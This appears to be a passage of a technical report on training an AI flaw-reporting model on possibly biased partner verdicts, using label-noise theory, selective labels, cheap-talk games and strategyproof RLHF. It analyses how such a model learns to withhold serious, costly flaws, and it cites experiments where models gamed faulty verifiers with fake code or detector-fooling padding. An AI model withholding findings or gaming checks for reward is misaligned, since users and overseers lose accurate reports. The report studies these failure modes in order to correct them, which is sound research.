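Partners make mistakes even when they have nothing to gain. Statisticians have long studied how to learn from recorded answers, or *labels*, that are sometimes wrong, and they call the errors *label noise*. Their simplest model shows which errors a developer can correct without knowing anything about motives. It assumes that every verdict is either "real" or "not real", that each mistake is independent of the others, and that the partner's false denial rate α and false confirmation rate β are the same for every finding.

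### Constant error rates

The chance that the partner confirms a finding, given earlier as η(1 − α) + (1 − η)β, can be rearranged as

(1 − α − β)η + β.

Suppose a partner denies a real flaw with probability α and confirms a false finding with probability β. The chance that the partner confirms a finding then changes linearly with the probability that the finding is real, from β when it is certainly false to 1 − α when it is certainly real. If α + β is below 1, the partner is more likely to confirm the more probable of two findings. A model that learns to predict confirmations will then rank findings in the right order, even if the partner denies 40% of real flaws. If α + β equals 1, verdicts contain no information about whether a finding is real, and if it is above 1, the order is reversed.

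*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) proves a related result for AUC, a common measure of ranking that gives the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Training a model to maximise AUC on noisy labels leads towards the same ranking as training on clean labels, even when the error rates are unknown.

However, the cut-off for reporting does change. Suppose the model should report any finding that is more likely real than not. With α at 30% and β at 5%, the partner confirms a finding that is equally likely to be real or not (η = 0.5) only 37.5% of the time. If the model reports only what the partner will probably confirm, it withholds every finding with η below about 0.69. The model should instead use a cut-off of (1 − α + β)/2 for the predicted chance of confirmation, which is 37.5% here.

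A developer who knows the two rates can use the lower cut-off, or convert each predicted chance of confirmation, c, back into a probability that the flaw is real, using η = (c − β)/(1 − α − β). *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) describes a correction of this type, which adjusts the model's outputs after training without changing the training itself.

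### Correcting the loss

It is also possible to correct the training. Many training methods use a *loss*, a penalty for each prediction that the algorithm tries to make small, in place of a reward. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to compute a loss from noisy labels that is right on average. Let L₁ be the loss a prediction deserves if the flaw is real, and L₀ the loss it deserves if the flaw is not. In this report's notation, the corrected loss is

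after a confirmation: [(1 − β)L₁ − αL₀] / (1 − α − β)

after a denial: [(1 − α)L₀ − βL₁] / (1 − α − β).

To see why this works, suppose a flaw is real. The partner confirms it with probability 1 − α and denies it with probability α. Weighting the two lines by these probabilities gives −α(1 − α)L₀ from the first and +α(1 − α)L₀ from the second, so the L₀ terms cancel. The coefficients of L₁ add up to (1 − α)(1 − β) − αβ = 1 − α − β, and dividing by this factor leaves an average of exactly L₁. The same steps give L₀ for a flaw that is not real. Individual verdicts still mislead the model, but over many verdicts the average loss is the same as an honest and infallible partner would have produced.

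The formula also works for rewards. Suppose the developer wants to give +1 for a real flaw and −1 for a false one, and the partner denies half of all real flaws but never confirms a false one. The corrected reward is then +3 for a confirmation and −1 for a denial. A real flaw earns +3 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages to the intended +1.

The correction makes training less stable. If α + β is 0.9, the formula divides by 0.1, which magnifies chance variation in the verdicts tenfold, so the developer needs many more verdicts. Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler method that keeps the original loss but gives errors on confirmed cases more weight than errors on denied ones. With α at 30% and β at 5%, the weights are 0.625 and 0.375. On artificial data, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong. Their proofs assume that the error rates are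 known and depend only on whether the correct label is positive or negative.

### A serious flaw that the model learns to withhold

A partner that dislikes expensive repairs will have different error rates for different findings. In the next example, whose figures are all invented, α varies with the cost of repair and β is zero, so the partner never confirms a false finding. The model receives +1 for a confirmation, −1 for a denial and 0 if it reports nothing.

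| | Cheap flaw | Serious, costly flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being real (η) | 60% | 90% |
| False denial rate (α) | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the partner confirms it | 57% | 45% |
| Average reward for reporting it | +0.14 | −0.10 |
| Average reward if every verdict were correct | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| Probability of being real after a denial | 7% | 82% |

Reporting the cheap kind of flaw earns a higher reward than staying silent, and reporting the serious kind earns a lower one. If the model can tell the two kinds apart, it learns to report only the cheap kind. With correct verdicts, it would report both, and the serious flaw would earn four times as much. In the calculation at the start of this report, a biased partner only lowered the reward for a costly finding. When the model can also stay silent, it learns to withhold a finding whose reward is below zero.

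The last row of the table follows from Bayes' rule. When β is zero, the probability that a denied finding is real is ηα / (ηα + 1 − η). Among 100 findings of the serious kind, 90 are real and 10 are false. The partner denies 45 of the real ones and all 10 false ones, so 45 of its 55 denials, or 82%, are wrong. Among 100 findings of the cheap kind, it denies 3 real ones and 40 false ones, so only 7% of its denials are wrong. The database records both kinds of denial as "not real", and training subtracts one point for each.

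With these rewards, reporting a flaw has a higher expected reward than staying silent only if η(1 − α) is above one half. So if the partner denies more than half of the real flaws of some kind, the model does best to stay silent about that kind, even when it is completely sure the flaw is real.

The developer could change the score for a denial from −1 to −0.8. Reporting the serious flaw would then earn an average of +0.01, so the model would report it. But when partners judge every finding correctly, the model would also report findings that are only 45% likely to be real, because these have the same chance of being confirmed.

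Correcting for the partner's average error rate does not fully solve the problem either. If the two kinds of finding are equally common, the partner denies 32% of real flaws overall. Dividing each chance of confirmation by 0.68 gives an estimated 84% probability that the cheap flaw is real and 66% that the serious one is. The model would now report both but still rank them in the wrong order, which matters to a partner with time to read only the top of the list.

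With a separate α for each kind, the same division gives the correct 60% and 90%. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the corrected loss in this way. The version by Natarajan and colleagues is the special case in which the error rates do not vary. But the developer cannot work out the separate rates from the verdicts. A confirmation rate of 45% could come from a biased partner or from one that makes no errors but received more false findings, as with the denial rates in the previous section.

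*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves a general form of this limit. When noise varies with the case, the worst-case error has a floor proportional to the average noise rate, and additional noisy data cannot lower it. No algorithm can offer a better worst-case guarantee than simply fitting the noisy labels, unless the developer has some clean labels or makes a strong assumption about the data.

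Error rates that vary across findings are sometimes less harmful. Honest reviewers probably make most of their mistakes on doubtful findings. In that case the chance of confirmation can still rise with η, which preserves the ranking. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of label bias in medical data, includes a result of this kind for noise that is worst near the boundary between positive and negative cases. A partner that denies flaws because they are expensive doesn't fit this pattern, since its error rate can be highest for flaws that are plainly real.

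### No verdicts on silence

A partner can judge only the findings it receives. Once the model stops reporting a certain kind of serious flaw, it gets no more verdicts on such flaws, and its reward for silence is 0 whether or not a flaw was there. Because the verdicts can't reveal this mistake, the correction would have to come from elsewhere, such as an outside researcher who reports the same flaw.

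Computer scientists study this situation as "apple tasting". In the original problem, which *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces to Helmbold and colleagues in 1992, a learner at a packing plant tries to pick out bad apples by sight and finds out whether it was right about an apple only if it tastes it. The learner has to keep tasting some apples that look fine, or it will never discover that its rule is wrong. Fraud checks have the same structure, because a bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent only if it investigates.

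The problem is often manageable if the learner tastes enough items. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study a version in which the learner also chooses which item to consider next, as a company chooses which applicants to interview. They measure how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule in a given set. If the set is not too rich, the best learner's extra mistakes grow roughly with the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items bring about twice as many extra mistakes. Mistakes can grow as fast as the number of items when the set is too rich.

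For a model that reports flaws, tasting an apple means reporting a finding that it would normally withhold. This would help a model that had stopped reporting some kind of flaw through bad luck, for example because its first three findings of that kind happened to be false. It would not help with the serious flaw in the table, because the apple-tasting theory assumes that tasting reveals the truth, and the model would learn only the partner's verdict. Each additional report would earn −0.10 on average and make the model more likely to stay silent.

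Even honest verdicts can mislead when some are missing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows this with a small example that can be read as being about loans. Every applicant would repay, but 90% have one profile and 10% have another. The lender's model has a single setting, and any value above zero means lending only to the 10%. All of them repay, so retraining on the observed loans pushes the setting to its maximum, which is as far as it can get from the right value, even though every observed label is correct. Retraining on all applicants would push it to zero.

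One proposed method applies when a lender can bound the chance that a rejected applicant would have repaid. The lender trains its model against the worst case within those bounds. How far the trained model can be from the correct one depends on how wide the bounds are and how many applicants the lender rejects. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as training on complete data. To apply the method to flaws, a developer would have to record the findings its model withheld and have some independent idea of how often they were real.

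Standard corrections for unrepresentative samples give extra weight to cases that resemble the missing ones. This doesn't help with a kind of flaw that the model never reports, because there are no cases to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, conclude that such corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. They suggest filling in some of the missing labels using cases on which experts decide consistently. This would be risky with partners' verdicts, because partners who all dislike expensive repairs may also decide consistently.

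### Three ways to estimate reliability

All of the corrections above depend on knowing how often the partner is wrong. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck in practice, because earlier methods either assumed the error rates were known or needed clean labels, several labels per case, or further assumptions to estimate them.

**Comparing judges with each other.** In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers, such as doctors assessing the same patients, when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority opinion, and estimates each judge's α and β by comparing the judge's verdicts with that guess. It then uses these rates to make a better guess, giving reliable judges more influence. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

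The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose a finding has even odds of being real and three judges each have a β of 5%. A judge with an α of 10% confirms the finding, and two judges with an α of 40% each deny it. If the finding is real, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it is false, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045. The finding is therefore about 76% likely to be real, even though most of the judges denied it.

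In its basic form, the method assumes that each judge has fixed error rates and that the judges' mistakes are independent given the true answer. It also needs several judges for each finding, but a flaw in a company's private code normally gets only the company's verdict. Open-source findings suit the method better because an outside security firm and a maintainer may both have judged them.

**Treating denials as unlabelled.** A developer might trust confirmations, which usually commit the partner to some work, but treat every denied finding as unlabelled. Researchers call this *positive-unlabelled learning*, and Natarajan and colleagues point out that it is label noise in only one direction, with β equal to zero. Training uses the confirmed flaws as examples of real ones and treats the rest as an unknown mixture of real and false findings. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification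 with Missing Labels* (2021) explains that one common form of the method needs the overall share of positive cases instead of an error rate.

If a partner confirms half of its findings, it is denying 37.5% of the real ones if 80% of the findings are real, but only about 17% if 60% are. As the curl reports showed, the share of findings that are real depends on what counts as a real flaw.

The usual version of positive-unlabelled learning also assumes that the confirmed flaws are a fair sample of all the real ones, which is not true in the worked example. With equal numbers of the two kinds of finding, cheap flaws make up 40% of the real flaws but 56% of the confirmed ones. The method would stop the model from treating a denied serious flaw as false, but would still teach it that real flaws are mostly cheap.

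The most direct way to measure a partner's error rate is to give the partner some findings whose truth the developer already knows and count the mistakes. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) used labelled data in this way to estimate the error rates of automatic judges of mathematics and code, then used those rates to correct the training rewards. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code, compared with using the same judges uncorrected.

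Human partners would make this slower. The developer would need roughly 320 known real flaws to estimate an α of about 30% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. If α depends on how much work a repair takes, the developer needs about that many for each level of work. The partner must also treat the known cases like any others. The developer would learn little about how a partner responds to a flaw that takes a month to fix by planting one that takes a minute. Seeded findings can also encourage honest verdicts, as a later section explains.

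### Why more partners may not help

Pooling verdicts from many partners removes mistakes that differ from one partner to the next, but not mistakes they share. If every partner denies half of its serious flaws, the average confirmation rate for findings of that kind settles at 45%. Adding partners makes this figure more precise, but it still measures how often partners confirm the findings, not how often the findings are correct.

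Majority voting reduces accuracy when independent voters are usually wrong, just as it improves accuracy when they are usually right. Suppose each partner independently denies a certain kind of real flaw 60% of the time. A single partner then confirms such a flaw 40% of the time, a majority of 11 partners about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

The method of Dawid and Skene is vulnerable too, because it starts from the majority's verdicts. Suppose four partners deny nearly all costly flaws, and an independent tester, the only reliable judge, correctly confirms them. The method will treat the tester's answers as false confirmations and lower its estimate of the tester's accuracy.

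Judges can make the same errors even when they have no shared interest. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Partners who face the same disclosure rules, use the same severity guidelines and have the same backlog would probably also provide less information than an equal number of independent partners. A judge with different incentives would add more information than another partner of the same kind.

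### Reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers

Since 2025, researchers have tested similar questions on language models, using automatic checkers instead of partners. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a checker, or *verifier*, marks each one right or wrong to set the reward. A verifier that rejects a correct answer makes the same kind of error as a partner that denies a real flaw, so the verifier's error rates correspond to α and β.

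Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found in *Rate or Fate?* that the direction of learning depends on J = 1 − α − β, the slope of the line at the start of this section. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. In their theory, noise that leaves J positive affects the speed of training but not where it ends, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the time needed. When they trained a small Qwen model on Python problems, learning reversed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

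J is positive for both kinds of flaw in the worked example (0.95 and 0.5), so real flaws earn more than false ones. But Rad and colleagues compare right and wrong answers that the same verifier marks with the same error rates. The model in the example can also stay silent, which always earns 0 and which no partner judges. A positive J does not guarantee that real flaws earn more than silence.

Their equations also suggest that silence would be hard to unlearn, because training can only strengthen answers that the model still sometimes gives. By their formula, even with a perfect verifier, a model that gives the right answer 1% of the time improves about 127 times more slowly than one that gives it half the time. If reporting and silence behaved like right and wrong answers in these equations, a partner that became honest later would correct the habit of silence only slowly.

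#### Random errors

Several experiments support the claim that models can tolerate random errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for some training questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, however, so the tolerance depends on the model.

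Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short programming problems and sometimes reversed all the marks for a problem at once. Average scores stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at rates of 40% and above. The uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. They drew new random errors each time a problem came up and state that their experiments do not cover a verifier with lasting blind spots, the case that most resembles a partner with a fixed dislike of certain findings.

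False confirmations seem to do more damage than false denials at the same rate. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model trained with a standard method averaged 48.4% across six benchmarks with a clean verifier, 47.8% with 10% false denials, and 46.8% with 10% false confirmations. Rad and colleagues also found that false confirmations did more damage in code generation. Gupta and Joshi reported scores at J = 0.3 of 16.0 when most errors were false denials and 14.6 when most were false confirmations, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The errors in these experiments were random, and the models had to answer every question, so they could not learn to stay silent in response to false denials.

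Noise can lower the final result as well as delay it. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the final result when training includes a common penalty for moving too far from the original model. Gupta and Joshi think this penalty, along with fixed training budgets, explains much of the disagreement with Rad and colleagues, whose finding about the final result holds without the penalty.

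Errors from real annotators may do more harm than artificial ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that some earlier evidence that models tolerate wrong labels came from labels that were partly correct. After they rechecked the labels, models trained on truly wrong ones did 8–10% worse in mathematics than models trained on clean data. In a task that required models to turn questions into database queries, human annotators' mistakes reduced accuracy by 5–12%.

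#### Systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, come closest to testing a biased partner. They trained small models on arithmetic with verifiers that each made the same mistake every time. One verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models learned to leave out the mark and then improved almost as usual. Another verifier rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

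The models could avoid these false denials without giving worse answers, because a sum is still correct without the formatting mark. But the cost of repairing a flaw is part of the flaw. A model could avoid the denial by understating the flaw or not reporting it, and both would make its reports worse. Egashira and colleagues also note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there and can at best stop improving. Their models gained nothing by staying silent, but if training penalized denials and not silence, a model could be expected to stop reporting.

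Consistent false confirmations did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that when a verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", one model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier, because the model learned to write fake code followed by an arbitrary number. A partner that approves anything resembling a familiar warning might encourage a similar habit. However, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some wrong answers through and concluded that wrong answers should not multiply if the tests still separate right from wrong on average.

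A judge's error rate can vary from case to case even when the judge has no stake in the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic verifier, working without an answer key, that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Training a model on its verdicts would discourage correct work on hard problems, much as the partner in the worked example discourages reports of costly flaws.

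Occasional correct verdicts helped in some of these experiments. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier in one training step out of ten was mostly enough to make a plateau temporary, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that the faulty verifier rewarded and combined it with correct answers.

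Rechecking only the rejected answers may take less work. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues (2025) that sends about 10% of rejections to a second verifier, uses the results to estimate the false denial rate, and corrects the training accordingly. In a test where the main verifier rejected certain formats, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2, though gains with real verifiers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. A developer could do the same with partners by having independent testers re-examine a tenth of all denials. The testers would have to sample expensive and cheap findings separately, because the correction assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. When Zhu and Kang tried the correction on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, it failed even with the true error rates.

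## When a self-interested judge misreports

The corrections in the previous section treat a partner's error rates as fixed. But a partner that chooses its verdicts can change them in response to how the developer uses them. Economists study such situations as games. They specify what each side knows and wants, then look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

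### A simple reporting game

Suppose a partner investigates a finding and learns for certain whether the flaw is real. The partner then confirms or denies the finding, and the developer trains on the answer. Confirming takes the partner c days of work. Denying a real flaw is as bad for the partner as losing h days of work, counting both the risk that someone exposes the denial and the harm the partner expects from a worse model. The partner has no reason to confirm a false finding, so β is zero. It denies a real flaw whenever c is greater than h.

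If repair times are spread evenly between 0 and 10 days and h is 6, the partner denies 40% of real flaws. In the earlier examples, a biased partner denied some flaws that take long to repair and confirmed others, as if by chance. This partner confirms every real flaw that takes less than six days to repair and denies every one that takes longer. For the flaws that take longer, α is 100%, so 1 − α − β is zero. The verdicts on those flaws contain no information, and computing the corrected loss would mean dividing by zero.

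Confirmations are completely reliable in this game because the judge confirms only real flaws. But if 80% of findings are real, 32 of every 52 denials (62%) are false.

The developer might respond by giving denials less weight in training. A partner with an interest only in the record would keep answering as before, since its incentives have not changed, but a partner with an interest in the model might start denying doubtful findings as well to make up for the lost weight. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who label training data become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. An error rate measured before the developer makes this correction may therefore soon be out of date, at least for partners who care what the model learns.

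### How much a biased severity rating can convey

Partners also rate how severe a flaw is. Suppose a rating goes only to the developer, who uses it to teach the model how to rate similar flaws. Economists call such a message *cheap talk* because it is free to send, commits the sender to nothing, and can't be checked by anyone else. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a biased but better-informed sender can convey this way.

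In the standard example, the true severity m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the partner knows it. The developer picks a rating y for the model to learn and loses (y − m)². The partner loses (y − m + b)², so it always wants a rating b below m. Both sides know the bias b.

Exact reporting can't be an equilibrium here. With b at 0.1, a partner that expected the developer to believe its report would report a flaw of severity 0.8 as 0.7. If the developer anticipated this and added 0.1 to every report, the partner would report 0.6 instead. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender, here the partner, reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

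The developer's best response to each message is the midpoint of its interval. A partner whose flaw lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or the boundary would move. This condition makes each interval shorter than the one below it by 4b. If the top interval has length d, then N intervals have a combined length of Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d has to be positive, N distinguishable messages are possible only if

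2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. The partner can tell the developer whether the severity is below or above 0.7, and the developer responds with 0.35 or 0.85. For a flaw of exactly 0.7, the partner would like a rating of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85. The lower interval is wider because the partner is tempted to send the lower message, which makes that message less informative. Once b reaches 0.25, even two messages are impossible, so the developer learns nothing and does best to choose 0.5 every time.

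Many severity scales have four levels: low, medium, high and critical. For all four to stay distinct, b must be below 1/24, or about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. A partner that wants ratings one full point lower can still use all four words, but the developer can distinguish only two groups of flaws. A scale with ten levels would need a bias below 0.06 points, so adding levels to the form won't extract more information from a biased partner. The formula gives only the maximum number of levels the developer can distinguish, because there is always another equilibrium in which the developer ignores the ratings and the partner has no reason to make them meaningful.

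The partner loses from this too. Its average loss is always the developer's plus b², so before it sees any particular flaw, it would also prefer a more informative exchange. When b is 0.1, the developer's average squared error is 0.083 with no information and 0.031 with two messages. If the developer could commit to accepting every rating as given, the partner would rate flaws 0.1 too low and the error would be at most 0.01. So when the bias is small, the developer may do better by promising to accept ratings as given than by trying to correct them for bias, provided partners believe the promise.

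The example assumes the same bias at every severity, but a partner's wish for a lower rating probably grows with the size of the repair. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) extends the analysis to small biases that depend on the true state. A more serious limitation is that the partner in the model still wants severe flaws to get higher ratings than mild ones. A partner that wanted the lowest possible rating for every flaw would always send whichever message produced that rating, so its messages would carry no information. A company that cares only about its repair deadlines would come close to wanting this.

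*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If a partner has to support a denial with a test anyone can run, its situation is closer to verifiable disclosure than if it only has to press a button.

### One strategic labeler among many

Sobel and Crawford's model has a single sender, but a developer would probably train on verdicts from many partners. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when people who label a language model's outputs try to steer the result. A training method is *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

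In their model, each of k labelers compares n pairs of outputs and says which one in each pair is better. Every output has known features, and a labeler's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that differ between labelers. An honest labeler usually picks the output with the higher reward, and more reliably when the difference is large. A strategic labeler answers as if it had different weights. The developer never sees the real weights and wants the model that gives the labelers the highest average reward.

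Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing training methods are not strategyproof, using examples small enough to work by hand. One of them can be restated in terms of flaw-finding. Suppose the first partner values only precision, meaning few false alarms, and the second values only coverage. The developer has to choose between two models:

| | Precision | Coverage | Total benefit if both are honest | Apparent total after the lie |
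|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the partners answer honestly, the developer picks model A. The first partner can do better by pretending to dislike coverage as much as it likes precision, which cancels the second partner's preference and makes model B look better. The first partner's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second partner's falls from 0.5 to 0.

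A single labeler who lies can eliminate almost all of the benefit. In another of their constructions, with numbers chosen for convenience, ten labelers each get a benefit of 0.1 from model A and none from model B. An eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Model B also has a feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh labeler claims to value this feature as strongly as the method allows, which slightly outweighs the other ten combined. The developer therefore chooses B, and the total benefit is 0.01 instead of about 1.

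This is a worst case, with ten mild preferences and one extreme claim. The method infers how strongly labelers feel from how consistently they answer, so a labeler can exaggerate by answering the same way every time. A partner that denied every finding of a certain kind would appear to care enormously about that kind. If the developer instead gave +1 for each confirmation and −1 for each denial, every verdict would count the same, and a single partner could not gain weight this way. It could still supply most of the verdicts on a kind of flaw that few other partners have.

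### The price of removing the incentive

A developer could look for a strategyproof training method, meaning one that gives nobody a reason to lie, but such a method can lose most of the possible benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit. That is 20% with five labelers and 1% with a hundred.

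The proof turns elections into training problems, so that a strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule. It then uses a theorem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s: when there are at least three options, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either let one fixed voter decide every time or limit the outcome to two fixed options. If the rule may use chance, it can also be a lottery over rules of these two types. Both types can produce bad outcomes. Suppose one of five labelers always decides, and its favourite model is worth 1 to it and almost nothing to the others. Another model, which it likes slightly less, is worth about 1 to all five. The total benefit is then about 1 when it could have been about 5.

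The bound rules out any method that is perfectly strategyproof and always comes close to the best outcome. It describes the worst possible conflict, so it does not predict how much a typical group of partners would lose.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues then add an assumption that makes a better compromise possible. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of each labeler's weights, meaning the weights that make that labeler's observed answers most probable. It puts a margin of error around each estimate. For each feature, it then finds every median weight across labelers that is possible within those margins. It chooses the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

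Using the median removes the benefit of exaggeration. Suppose five partners put weights of −2, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some feature, so the average is 1.6 and the median is 2. If the first partner reports −100 instead, the average falls to −18 but the median is still 2. That partner can move the median only by reporting a number above 2, which would move it further from the partner's own weight of −2.

The added assumption is that the developer can set each feature of the model's behaviour independently. The developer can then maximise every feature with a positive median and minimise every feature with a negative one, so a judge can't gain on one feature by lying about another. The example with precision and coverage violates this assumption, because the developer could choose only between two fixed packages. Real flaw-finders often violate it too. If a partner has time to read only ten findings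 a week, more reports about encryption mean fewer about something else.

Under this assumption, the method would be exactly strategyproof if the developer could see the weights that labelers reported. Because the developer has to estimate them from noisy choices, a small incentive to misreport remains. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so four times as many comparisons cut it by about half. The gain also depends on how well those comparisons cover everything the model might do, and good coverage is hard to get from partners' verdicts. If a partner never receives findings about some kind of flaw, the developer has almost no data for estimating the partner's weight on it, and a model that has learned to withhold such findings will not produce the missing comparisons.

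The gap between the resulting model and the best one has two parts. One shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The other is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labelers and n is the number of comparisons from each, so if k doubles, n must quadruple to keep this part the same. According to the abstract of the version that Kleine Buening and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, the algorithm converges to the best model as labelers and samples increase.

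For the algorithm to approach the best model for the group, the median of the labelers' weights has to approach their average. This happens when preferences are spread evenly around the middle, but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of partners would mildly prefer fewer warnings about old encryption, with a weight of −1, and 40% badly need the warnings, with a weight of +4. The average is +1, so the best model for the group would give the warnings. But the median is −1 however many partners there are, so the algorithm would suppress them.

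Kleine Buening and colleagues support all of this with proofs. They did not train a language model or observe how people behave under the algorithm, so we don't yet know whether real labelers would understand the median well enough to stop exaggerating.

### Other rules, and other assumptions about what judges want

Whether a median rule encourages honesty depends on what the judges want. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume that labelers want influence for its own sake, so under a median rule each labeler wants the developer to select their own answer. In equilibrium, all the labelers report the same arbitrary number, which may be unrelated to what any of them believes.

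Hao and Duan instead start with equal weights and lower each labeler's weight after every round according to that labeler's squared error. This rewards honest probabilities. Labelers who think an answer is 70% likely to be preferred have an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they report 100%. Over time, the most accurate labelers keep the most weight. Hao and Duan prove that the total extra error, compared with relying on the best labeler from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Under plain averaging, it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

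The scheme requires the developer to learn the right answer after each round, which Hao and Duan assume comes from customers' experience of the updated model. But the developer may not learn whether a disputed flaw is real unless an attacker exploits it or an independent tester checks it. Their simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes, so they illustrate the mathematics but don't show that people respond as predicted. The penalty is a loss of influence, so it also wouldn't deter a partner that doesn't want influence, such as a company that denies flaws to avoid repair deadlines.

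In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside the problem of estimating preferences and study which rules for combining them are strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can gain by misreporting. One strategyproof family of rules holds a separate vote on each question the model might face, and extra support for an answer can never make that answer less likely. A labeler who votes against its own preference can therefore only hurt itself. The family includes *random dictatorship*, in which the developer draws a labeler at random and follows that labeler's choice.

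They also find that ordinary training on pooled, anonymous labels acts much like random dictatorship, with the model answering each question roughly as a randomly chosen labeler would. If labelers always chose the answer they preferred, and the training questions matched the ones the model later faced, the training would be strategyproof. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, because the two papers analyse different methods. The methods that a single liar can ruin add up how strongly labelers feel, so a labeler can gain by exaggerating, whereas a vote counts only which side each labeler is on.

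Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship, which ignores the strength of preferences, can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They then calculated the loss using people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. In all four cases the loss was limited, because such extreme conflicts did not arise. The people in these datasets were not trying to manipulate anything, so the results are better evidence of how much benefit the rule loses than of whether it would keep anyone honest.

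### When most judges want the same thing

A median also protects the developer from judges who would lie under any rule, as long as most judges are honest. Suppose 11 judges rate a flaw whose true severity is 8 out of 10, and the honest ones all say 8 while the dishonest ones all say 0. The median stays at 8 with up to five dishonest judges, but drops to 0 with six or more.

| Judges who say 0 | Average rating | Median rating |
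|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0 |

Up to five dishonest judges have no effect on the median. If the honest judges disagreed, those five could push the median down a little, but never below the lowest honest rating. With a sixth dishonest judge, the median drops to 0, which is further from the truth than the average is. Partners who all face repair costs and deadlines could easily form such a majority without speaking to each other.

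Other protections against blocs weaken in the same way. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes capping a group's incentive to manipulate at a level that rises with the group's true share of the population. This would restrain a large bloc of partners less than a small one, and nearly all partners may dislike expensive repairs.

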